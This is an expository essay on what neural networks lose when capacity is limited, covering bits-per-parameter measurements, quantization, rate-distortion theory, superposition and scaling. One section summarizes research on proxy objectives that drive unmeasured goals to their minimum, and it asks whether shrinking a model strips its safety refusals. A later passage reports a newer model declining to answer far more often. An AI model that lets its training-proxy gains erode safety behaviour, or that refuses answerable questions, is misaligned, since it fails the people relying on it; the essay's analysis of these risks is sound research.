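# What Neural Networks Sacrifice When Capacity Is Limited

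## What does it mean for a model to run short of capacity?

The capacity of a neural network is how much information about its training data it can hold, which researchers usually measure in bits. When the data contains more than that, the network loses some of it. Small language models, which are networks that produce text, show this loss. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained several of them on English Wikipedia and tested them on multiple-choice questions about facts in it. They estimated how often each fact appeared by counting the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer. A model with 208 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, correctly answered 88.7% of the questions about facts that appeared at least 1,024 times and 29.1% of those about rarer facts. A 360-million-parameter model of the same design improved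 only on the rarer facts, to 32.7%, and did slightly worse, if anything, on the common ones, at 85.4%.

A network that is short of capacity may lose some content and keep the rest, rather than getting a little worse at everything. Theory predicts what an ideal learner would lose first, but experiments on small and shrunken models do not always match that prediction. The order matters most for safety behaviours, such as refusing to help build a weapon, because a developer who makes a model cheaper to run would want to know whether it lost those refusals along with the trivia. Writers often say that a network "sacrifices" or "chooses" things, but these words are shorthand for the result of a numerical procedure and imply no intention.

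### Training and shrinking

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit for an even chance and about ten bits for one chance in a thousand. Perplexity, a common measure for finished models, is the same average on a different scale. Because the loss is an average, a pattern that appears in every paragraph affects it a lot, while a fact that appears twice in the whole training set barely affects it.

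Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model predicts tokens in a huge, mixed body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, narrower set of text. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave honestly.

A 7-billion-parameter model needs over 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, according to the figures in *TernaryLM* (2026), so developers shrink models in three main ways. Pruning removes weights, and the share removed is called the sparsity. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, for example as an 8-bit or 4-bit integer (int8 or int4). Many pruning and quantization methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to decide which weights to remove or how to round them. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

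### Four ways to run short

**The model was too small during training.** The training loss determines what the model learns from the start. The model never firmly learns content that does little to lower the average loss, so it doesn't have that content to lose later.

A model can run short of capacity when someone shrinks it after training. Pruning and rounding alter weights that often serve several purposes at once, so the model may lose different things from those it would have sacrificed to minimize the loss if it had been trained at the smaller size. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes training a ternary model, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, from converting a finished model into one, because the conversion must preserve everything the model has already learned.

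Training a model at low precision and quantizing it after training seem to fail differently. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies at five levels of precision. With a standard training schedule, the ternary models ended with as little as 6% of the capacity of identical 16-bit models, but they had acquired much more earlier in training and then lost it. A different schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) multiplied final capacity by 2.7 at 25 million parameters and by 4.3 at 50 million. Much of the shortfall therefore came from how the models were trained rather than from a lack of room. For models quantized after training to below 4 bits, the methods tested recovered no measurable capacity. The paper also notes that loss and scores on standard tasks, the usual checks, show only modest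 harm from ternary training, so a model can lose most of its facts with little change in either measure.

A model can lose old content when it is trained further on something else. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters, and the loss now covers only the new data, so nothing in the training preserves the old content. Researchers call this damage interference. It probably depends more on which old content shares parameters with the new than on how rare the old content was.

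How much information fine-tuning stores in a model depends on the training method. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own successful attempts. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original model frozen, so the result shows how much new information training stores but not what it would overwrite.

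**The model has little time or memory when it answers.** Its parameters are intact, but it fails at retrieval or calculation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that this explains many of the failures in the largest models. Those models had stored facts from little-read Wikipedia pages at nearly the same rate as facts from popular pages, but they were much worse at producing them directly.

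Reasoning before answering can help a model recall a fact that is hard to reach, but not one it never stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on factual questions of graded obscurity, including 30 models that could run with or without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised scores by 2.3 percentage points on average, with the largest gain on moderately hard questions and none on the most obscure. This is probably consistent with the earlier finding on unpopular Wikipedia pages, since their subjects are still much better known than some in Li's hardest tier, such as computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations.

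A model's score can also fall without any loss of knowledge if it declines to answer more often. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of Li's questions correctly, while the later Claude Opus 4.8 answered only 61.9% correctly. The later model declines far more often, and Li thinks this explains the drop better than forgetting does.

### Measuring capacity in bits

Simple counting gives a ceiling, and a proof in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) sets it out. A model with *W* parameters of *b* bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ possible settings. If there are *K* questions with *V* possible answers each, there are $V^K$ possible answer sheets. A design that can store any of those sheets needs at least one setting per sheet, so

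$$bW \ge K \log_2 V.$$

Trained models come nowhere near using every bit of every weight, so how much they do use has to come from experiment.

In the best-known experiment, from *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) generated up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program drew the values at random (except the city of work, which follows from the employer) and wrote them up as short English biographies, using 50 sentence templates for each attribute. Because the values are random, we can calculate exactly how much information they contain, which is about 47.6 bits per person, plus a few bits for the name.

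The score uses only the loss on the tokens that carry facts. A model scores all the bits of a fact if it gives the correct employer with certainty, none if it guesses evenly among the 263 employers, and something in between if its guess is partly informed. Dividing the total bits by the number of parameters gives a capacity ratio.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, for deep and shallow networks, and even for networks without MLP layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

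Allen-Zhu and Li then quantized the finished models. Going from 16 bits to int8 halved the memory the models used with no noticeable loss of facts, even in models that were already full. An int8 weight can hold at most 8 bits, so these models were using about a quarter of the maximum. Going to int4 cut the ratio to 0.7 bits per parameter. They tested only one quantization package, so the drop at int4 may be due as much to that package as to 4-bit storage.

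Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits (64 times 11), and no string helped to predict another. If a trained model can encode one of its training strings in 300 bits, the parameters must hold the other 404 bits of information about that string. The researchers enlarged the training set until the total number of bits saved across all strings stopped rising, and took that plateau as the capacity. It was 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%, which fits the int8 result: many of the bits in a weight hold no content.

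Allen-Zhu and Li computed the lower figure, 2, from the loss and tested quantization separately, so Morris and colleagues are mistaken when they say it was estimated "via quantization". The difference between 2 and roughly 3.6 more likely comes from what the models had to store and how long they trained.

A biography model has to produce English sentences as well as facts, but the score counts only the facts. The model can also use the facts it stores. After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, the models could answer questions about the other half, whereas a model trained on random strings only has to continue them. The random strings are also repeated far more often. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so each string in a set just big enough to fill their 6.9-million-parameter model would appear more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000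 times for each biography. Training length affects the result in this kind of test. When Tan and colleagues repeated it by retraining all the weights of a small model, the measured capacity rose from 3.04 bits per parameter at 16,000 steps to 3.95 at 256,000. Nobody has yet worked out how much of the gap between the two results each difference explains.

Other set-ups give different numbers. The LoRA adapters that Tan and colleagues trained held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. At nearly the same size, an adapter attached to the MLP layers held 50% more than one attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorized random labels reached only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the design, the training and the data together, so these experiments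 support little more than a rough estimate of 1 to 4 bits per parameter for an ordinary model.

### How many facts fit in a billion parameters?

A fact with ten equally likely answers, such as which of ten departments a person works in, contains $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. A model with 1 billion parameters that stores 2 bits per parameter holds 2 billion bits, or about 600 million such facts. The other measured ratios of bits per parameter give a wide range of totals.

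| Measured on | Bits per parameter | Ten-way facts in 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, 16-bit training (Morris and colleagues) | 3.51 | about 1.06 billion |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures, 16-bit or int8 (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | about 600 million |
| Biographies, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | about 300 million |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | about 240 million |
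| Biographies, quantized to int4 after training (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.7 | about 210 million |

Real models hold far fewer facts, partly because the calculation above counts only the bits needed to store the answers. A model must also store whom the facts are about. In the biography experiment, which draws a million people from 160 million possible names, each name takes about 7 bits, twice as many as the fact itself. Grammar, reasoning and general patterns also use the same parameters. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this structured knowledge crowds out random facts, and that the capacity left for them is orders of magnitude below the parameter count.

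Repetition is probably the tightest constraint. If each statement of a fact takes ten tokens, showing a model 600 million facts 1,000 times each would take 6 trillion tokens that contained nothing else. But in real text, a few facts recur constantly and most appear rarely, as the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

A model can also store fewer useful facts because of the other text it trains on. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of a training set with biographies of people who rarely reappeared, and kept the useful biographies at 100 exposures each. Capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking each useful biography with a special token, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. So a model can fail to store useful facts while it still has room for them, because nothing in its training distinguished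 them from the rest of the text.

Better training methods do not seem to have changed how many facts a model stores per parameter. Across 100 models openly released from September 2023 to June 2026, Li found that scores on obscure facts rose with parameter count, but release date made no detectable difference after controlling for size.

The sum is far from what an actual model of about this size does in practice. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with roughly a billion parameters, for scholarly references on 24 topics. Of the 215 references the model produced, 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with the year of publication changed.

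## What would an ideal learner drop first?

An ideal learner that is short of capacity would first drop the information whose loss raises its error least per bit freed. This comes from rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded to study lossy compression, or storing data in too few bits to recover it exactly. The theory gives the lowest error any method could reach with a given number of bits. Real training may fall well short of that limit, but the limit is a definite standard to compare it with.

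### Splitting a budget of bits

The rate is the number of bits spent on storing something, and the distortion is the error left afterwards. The rate-distortion function $R(D)$ is the lowest rate that keeps the distortion at or below $D$. If $X$ is the original quantity, $\hat X$ is the stored version and average squared error is the measure of distortion, then

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat x \mid x)\,:\;E[(X-\hat X)^2]\le D} I(X;\hat X).$$

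Here $I(X;\hat X)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits the stored version reveals about the original. The minimum is over every way of storing $X$ that meets the error limit.

For a quantity that follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance $\sigma^2$, lecture slides from Linköping University derive the formula

$$R(D) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{for } D \le \sigma^2, \qquad R(D)=0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

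The proof starts from the fact that the bits needed equal the uncertainty about $X$ before storage minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The remaining error has a variance of at most $D$, and a Gaussian has the most uncertainty of any distribution with a given variance, so the remaining uncertainty is at most that of a Gaussian with variance $D$. Subtracting this from the original uncertainty gives the formula above. With no bits, the best guess is the average, which gives a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. Each added bit cuts the squared error to a quarter.

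Suppose a weather service has to store each day's temperature at three distant towns, as a difference from the seasonal average. The differences are independent and Gaussian, with a variance of 16 at an inland town, 4 on the coast and 1 on an island. The service has 2 bits a day for all three towns. (Fractions of a bit make sense because it can encode many days together.)

Engineers find the best split by reverse water-filling. They set one error level, $\lambda$, for all the towns. Each town whose variance is above $\lambda$ gets just enough bits to bring its error down to $\lambda$. The other towns get no bits, so their errors equal their variances. Engineers then adjust $\lambda$ until the bits add up to the budget. TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* compares this to pouring distortion into the weak components. In the weather example, $\lambda$ is 2, so the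 inland town gets $\tfrac12\log_2(16/2) = 1.5$ bits, the coast gets $\tfrac12\log_2(4/2) = 0.5$ bits and the island gets none. The total squared error is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An equal split would leave an error of 8.3, and spending both bits on the inland town would leave 6.

The island gets nothing because a little more room would reduce the error more at either of the other towns. For a Gaussian quantity, the marginal value of a bit, or the rate at which error falls as bits are added, is $(2\ln 2)\,D$, where $D$ is the remaining error. That error is 2 inland and on the coast but only 1 on the island, so a small fraction of a bit reduces the error twice as much at either of the other towns. With a budget below 1 bit, the inland town would get all of it. Between 1 and 3 bits, the inland town and the coast share, and the island gets something only beyond 3 bits.

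### The weights in the objective

Now suppose the island has an airport, and the service counts squared errors there four times as heavily. In the calculation, this is the same as giving the island a variance of 4, which raises the water level to about 2.52.

| | Inland | Coast | Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Bits, all errors equal | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Squared error left | 2 | 2 | 1 |
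| Bits, island errors counted four times | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Squared error left, before weighting | 2.52 | 2.52 | 0.63 |

With the weather and the budget unchanged, the new objective took the island from no bits to an equal share with the coast, and errors in the other two towns grew. A smaller change in the weight might have had no effect. The water level was 2 and the island's variance is 1, so the island gets no bits until the service counts errors there more than twice as heavily.

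A language model's training loss contains weights of this kind, which come from frequency rather than being set individually. A fact that helps to predict a thousand tokens has ten times the weight of one that helps just as much with a hundred. If both facts take the same number of bits to store, the ideal learner drops the rarer one first. It also readily drops content that it could guess fairly well without storing. The formula above does not apply to facts, because they are not Gaussian, but the comparison of marginal values does. The same comparison applies to a model that must divide its capacity between two datasets. Rate-distortion theory can also give a lower bound on the factual errors of a model with limited memory.

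An ideal learner may also lose detail across many items instead of losing whole items. In *The geometry of efficient codes*, D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025) trained small image networks whose internal code could carry only a set amount of information. Each image had one vertical line in its upper half and one in its lower half, and each line could be in any of 13 positions. With a limit of about 14 bits, the networks represented both positions smoothly. With a limit of about 0.4 bits, they merged similar images into four types, in which each line was simply on the left or on the right. The researchers also trained some networks to classify the images as well as reconstruct them. At every limit, these networks reconstructed the images worse than networks trained only to reconstruct them, and the network with four classification tasks did worst.

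Changing the weights also can't make up for a severe shortage of capacity. In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) used similar networks on images of up to 50 squares and measured how accurately the number of squares could be read from the internal code. With a limit of about 72 bits, the average error was 5.08 squares. Adding an explicit counting objective reduced it to 3.70. Making the limit 100 times as high, without that objective, reduced it to 1.71.

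### How a network divides its dimensions

Each layer of a neural network represents the input as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. A "feature" is a property of the input that a network can represent, such as being written in French. In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction in the layer's space, and the list of numbers is the sum of the directions of all the features present.

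Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. A network with more features than dimensions must therefore leave out some features or let their directions overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that reading off one feature also picks up traces of the others.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. Errors on more important features counted more heavily in the loss. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped only the least important.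 At 90%, it stored all five, pointing toward the corners of a pentagon.

Opposite pairs work because the last step of this network, a function named ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. If two features point in opposite directions, the presence of one makes the reading for the other negative, and the ReLU removes it. The pair fails only when both features are present. Two independent features that are each present on 10% of inputs are both present on only 1%, so overlapping them usually adds much less error than dropping one. This depends on the ReLU being nonlinear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that any purely linear way of reading two such features from one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

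Features that tend to occur together are harder to overlap because they interfere often. When Elhage and colleagues gave the network too little room for such a pair, it stored roughly the sum of the two features and lost the difference between them. The image networks with the tightest limit similarly merged neighbouring line positions.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the choice between dropping and overlapping into an allocation problem. They defined the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

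$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the vector that represents the feature. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length in an opposite pair have ½ each, and a feature with no vector has 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. This is not capacity in bits, so "feature capacity" is a safer name for it.

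Suppose training finds the lowest possible loss, $L$. The marginal value of feature $i$ is $-\partial L/\partial C_i$, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more of a dimension. Scherlis and colleagues showed that there is then one threshold, $\tau$, for the whole layer, and every feature meets one of three conditions:

- The network ignores the feature ($C_i = 0$), and its marginal value is at or below $\tau$ even for the first sliver of a dimension.
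- The feature shares its space with others ($0 < C_i < 1$), and its marginal value is exactly $\tau$.
- The feature has a full dimension ($C_i = 1$), and its marginal value is still at or above $\tau$.

This is nearly the same as the rule for dividing the bits among the towns, where the inland town and the coast ended with equal marginal values and the island's was lower. The difference is that a feature can't use more than one dimension, whereas the inland town could always use more bits. The derivation assumes that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, and that each permitted division of capacity can be produced by some set of weights.

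Whether features share a dimension depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. With diminishing returns, each addition is worth less than the last, so the network does best by spreading capacity until the marginal values are equal. With increasing returns, extra capacity is worth most to a feature that already has a lot. If two equally important features each had half a dimension, moving capacity from one to the other would keep lowering the loss until one had the whole dimension and the other had nothing.

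Sparse features have diminishing returns. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, in which $v_i$ is the weight, or importance, of feature $i$. Its expected loss is

$$E[L] = (k-1)\sum_i \left(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 .$$

The first sum is the penalty for representing features too weakly, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The number $k$ is the kurtosis of the features, which grows as they become sparser. A large $k$ raises the penalty for missing features relative to the penalty for overlap, which favours sharing.

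Take four features with importances of 30, 14, 11 and 4, two dimensions to hold them, and $k = 9$. If a feature's values are spread evenly over a range when it is present, this corresponds to its being present on one input in five. The best allocation is then

$$C_i = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{4v_i}{\theta} - 1\right), \text{ limited to between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\theta$ is the level that makes the capacities add up to 2. It comes to 20. The feature with importance 30 gets a full dimension, those with 14 and 11 share the other dimension in parts of 0.6 and 0.4, and the network ignores the feature with importance 4. Dropping the 11 as well, so that the 14 had a dimension to itself, would raise the loss by almost 80%. But if each feature were present on more than 60% of inputs, $k$ would fall below 3 and returns would be increasing. The features with importances of 30 and 14 would then take a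 dimension each, and the network would drop the 11 along with the 4.

The order in which features lose capacity depends on their importance, and sparsity determines whether a feature near the cut-off loses some or all of its capacity.

Some features of language are far more frequent than others. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained similar toy networks on features whose frequency fell steadily with rank, as word frequencies do. They varied the weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights a little at every step. With strong weight decay, the networks represented the most frequent features cleanly and ignored the rest, and the loss closely followed the total frequency of the ignored features. With low or negative weight decay, the networks represented nearly all the features with some overlap and reached a lower loss at the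 same width. Frequent features still tended to get longer vectors, which overlapped less, so the networks kept the rare features but represented them less clearly.

The data and the width were the same in both cases, so a training setting alone determined whether rare features vanished or blurred. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition, the case in which rare features blur. That evidence concerns how models represent tokens, which may number more than 50,000 in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Facts stored across many layers may behave differently.

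### Content that the objective leaves out

If the weather service gave the island a weight of zero, the island would get no bits, however large the budget. The same argument has harsher consequences for something that already exists when optimization begins.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The machine's objective, called the proxy, counts only some of these attributes. All of them draw on shared resources, so at the limit of what is possible, raising one means lowering another. The paper's first theorem states that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed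 resources to raise one that the proxy counts. That would improve the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value of a state is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares may add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has each at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of about 14.1. In the version they simulated, the total rose at first and later fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the system maximized.

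A second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The weather example doesn't meet the second condition. An island with no bits has an error of 1, and the error can't go higher because the service can always guess the average.

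The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made a related argument about employees in 1991. When tasks compete for a worker's effort and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger bonuses for the measured tasks pull effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can work better than a bonus. If doing one task makes another easier, a bonus for the measured one may help both.

Neither argument is about a network's memory, so applying them to one means treating the attributes as a model's behaviours and the shared resource as its capacity. The theorem then implies that if a loss ignores a behaviour, further training on that loss will eventually take all the capacity the behaviour uses. This holds only if that capacity would help with something the loss measures and there is always something further to gain by taking it. Training must also continue long enough to find those gains,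 and the objective must stay fixed.

Real networks can break each of these conditions. A behaviour that doesn't affect the loss may depend on the same features as one that lowers it, in which case training preserves both. A large model may have spare capacity. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes weights only where doing so lowers the loss, so it doesn't specifically remove unused behaviours. It damages them when it changes weights they share with something else, and weight decay may gradually weaken the others. We can therefore use the theorem to identify which behaviours are unprotected, but not to predict whether training would remove them or how quickly.

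Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered remedies, including holding the attributes missing from the proxy constant while the machine improves the others, and repeatedly revising the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in value for each unit of resource spent on it, which is its marginal value. In the best possible state, all the sensitivities are equal. Revising the proxy converges on that state if the designer keeps choosing a proxy that contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine leaves the others unchanged. In the model, the designer must know the sensitivities to do this, and nobody knows them for a language model.

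### Do trained models come near the ideal?

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It measures how much information a model's internal representations carry about the text the model has read, and how much they carry about the text that comes next. An ideally compressed representation would keep only the information that helps with prediction, so the two amounts would be equal. The paper uses the ratio between them as a score, with 1 as the ideal.

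The study tracked OLMo2, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, information about the following text rose early in training. The models then spent most of the remaining training discarding information about the input, and came close to the bound. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the early phase but not the later one, and it wavered and slowly moved away from the bound. It also devoted more of its representation to individual tokens, and less to their context, than the larger models did. Across 47 open models, a score closer to 1 correlated with better results on six benchmarks, at 0.52.

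This is good evidence that large models discard much of what doesn't help them predict, but weaker evidence that they discard the right things in the right order. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound they used is simplified. The true limit may be stricter, in which case the larger models could be nearer to it than their scores suggest. More importantly, they measured information about the text the model is currently processing, mostly single tokens and runs of up to four. This differs from the information about the training data stored in the parameters, so a model could compress each sentence almost perfectly as it processes it and still have stored a poor selection of facts.

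In experiments on stored facts, networks fall further short of an ideal learner. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed heavy repetition to fill their capacity, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar's low-precision models lost facts because of a poor learning-rate schedule. An ideal learner would have neither problem, and a lack of capacity can't explain either one.

Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal efficiency either. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, 2026) compared people with deep vision networks. People traded accuracy against information smoothly, which is characteristic of nearly optimal coding. The networks had steeper and more brittle trade-offs, even when they were as accurate as people. The results for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model and the vision networks both suggest that a network can be some way from the ideal even if its headline score doesn't show it.

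### What the theory leaves out

Real training data differs from the weather example, which used independent Gaussian quantities. *Lossy compression theory*, from the Stanford Data Compression Class course notes, describes the Gaussian as a worst-case assumption when we know only the data's average, variances and correlations, so real data may need fewer bits than the formula gives. The contents of a training set are also far from independent. One grammatical rule helps with millions of sentences, and a fact about a city may depend on a fact about its country. The marginal value of an item therefore depends on what else the model has stored, which no fixed ranking of items can capture.

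The theory also assumes a decoder that can extract everything the stored bits contain, however much calculation that takes. A network can use only what its next layer is able to read, so a layer may hold content that is useless to the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues report that, if a single linear map has to read back every combination of features that may be present together, the layer needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of features in such a combination. More elaborate methods can work with a width roughly proportional to the number itself. Computing with features can require still more width than storing them. For some families of simple logical tasks, a network that can perform every task in the family has to be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

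Learning dynamics are probably the largest omission. Rate-distortion theory describes the best final allocation, but gradient descent moves in small steps and may not reach it. Elhage and colleagues saw this even with five features in two dimensions. Once one feature appeared about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best arrangement was to drop it and store the other four as two opposite pairs. But gradient descent had trouble moving between arrangements, and training often ended in the worse one. To get clean results, they had to train each network several times and keep the version with the lowest loss. Nobody does this with large language models, so what a model keeps may depend on its starting weights, its learning-rate schedule and the order of its data, as well as on marginal value.

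The theory also assumes that the budget is known when the learner decides what to store, but a developer who shrinks a finished model changes the budget afterwards. With 4 bits a day, the weather service would give about 2.33 to the inland town, 1.33 to the coast and 0.33 to the island. If the budget then fell to 2 bits, the best response would be to redo the allocation and give the island nothing. Halving every allocation would be simpler, and it is closer to what happens when a developer rounds all of a model's weights in the same way. But halving would leave a total error of 5.56, compared with 5 for the best split. The island would keep a sixth of a bit instead of none, and the inland town's error would be more than 50% larger than under the best split.

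## Do small models fail on rare material first?

Small models usually do fail on rare material first. When researchers control how often each item appears in the training data, small models learn the common items, and larger models also learn rarer ones. The order doesn't follow frequency exactly, because some items lower the loss more each time they appear, and some take fewer bits to store. Limited capacity is only part of the explanation. A small model may be able to represent a rare skill and still never learn it, because training on common material keeps undoing what it learned from the last rare example.

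### Skills in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta (unrelated to the quantization of weights). One quantum might retrieve a fact, and another might continue a numbered list. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and it should first learn the quanta that help with the most predictions. In this model, a larger network learns the same quanta as a smaller one, plus some less useful ones.

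This would explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly with size. The loss follows a power law: multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor always cuts the loss, above some floor, by the same proportion. Suppose that the $k$-th most used quantum helps with a share $p_k$ of all predictions, where

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

and that lacking a quantum adds a fixed amount $c$ to the loss on the predictions that need it. The loss of a network with the first $n$ quanta then exceeds the floor by

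$$L_n - L_\infty = c\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; \text{constant}\times n^{-\alpha}.$$

The sum covers only the quanta that the network lacks. If $\alpha$ is 1, the second quantum helps with a quarter as many predictions as the first, and the third with a ninth as many. All the quanta after the tenth together help with about a tenth as many predictions as the first, and all those after the hundredth with about a hundredth as many. Learning ten times as many quanta therefore leaves about a tenth of the excess loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times as many parameters also has about a tenth of the excess loss.

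More data extends the list more slowly. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a quantum, then when $\alpha$ is 1 it needs four times as much data to get twice as far down the list, because a quantum at twice the rank appears a quarter as often.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on a small puzzle with 500 versions, which appeared with frequencies that followed a power law. In each version, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. Networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons learned the versions roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the data, possibly because the starting weights influenced which versions a network learned.

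The evidence from language models was weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss fell as the number of parameters grew, with an exponent of about 0.083, so halving it would take more than 4,000 times as many parameters. According to the theory, the use of quanta should then fall from the most used to the least used with an exponent of about 1.08. The researchers checked this by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those that would change its parameters in similar ways. From largest to smallest, the sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

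Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one, which they could explain only by supposing that most tokens depend on many quanta. They also treated the quanta as independent, although one skill may require another. However, later work derives the prediction about the order of learning without assuming discrete pieces.

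### Grammar, then facts by frequency

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, treated a language model as a way of compressing its training data. In their theory, every sentence combines syntax (the ways of phrasing things) with a piece of knowledge. The syntax has a fixed size, while the knowledge grows with the data, and the frequencies of facts follow a power law.

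An ideal learner then picks up syntax much faster than facts. Pan and colleagues inferred that the frequencies of facts in a real set of web pages fall with an exponent of about 1.5. With an exponent of 1.5, ten times as much text cuts their bound on the error from syntax to about a tenth of its previous value, but their bound on the error from facts only to a little under half.

For a model with limited capacity, they posed nearly the same problem as the weather service had with its three towns. If fact $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and the model spends $m_i$ bits on it, leaving an error of $D_i(m_i)$, the best allocation minimizes

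$$\sum_i p_i D_i(m_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i \le C,$$

where $C$ is the capacity. Facts below a cut-off in frequency get no bits, like the island, and the number of facts above it grows in proportion to the capacity.

To test this, Pan and colleagues generated biographies of 400,000 imaginary people, much as Allen-Zhu and Li had done, but made some people appear far more often than others. They trained models with 3.4 million to 253 million parameters and divided the facts into four classes by frequency. As model size increased, loss on the most common class fell first and then levelled off. Loss on rarer classes began to fall only in larger models.

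A model with 7.2 million parameters never learned the facts that appeared fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the data. The theory suggests that more passes didn't help because each pass multiplies the count of every fact by the same factor, so the rare facts are still the least valuable ones to store.

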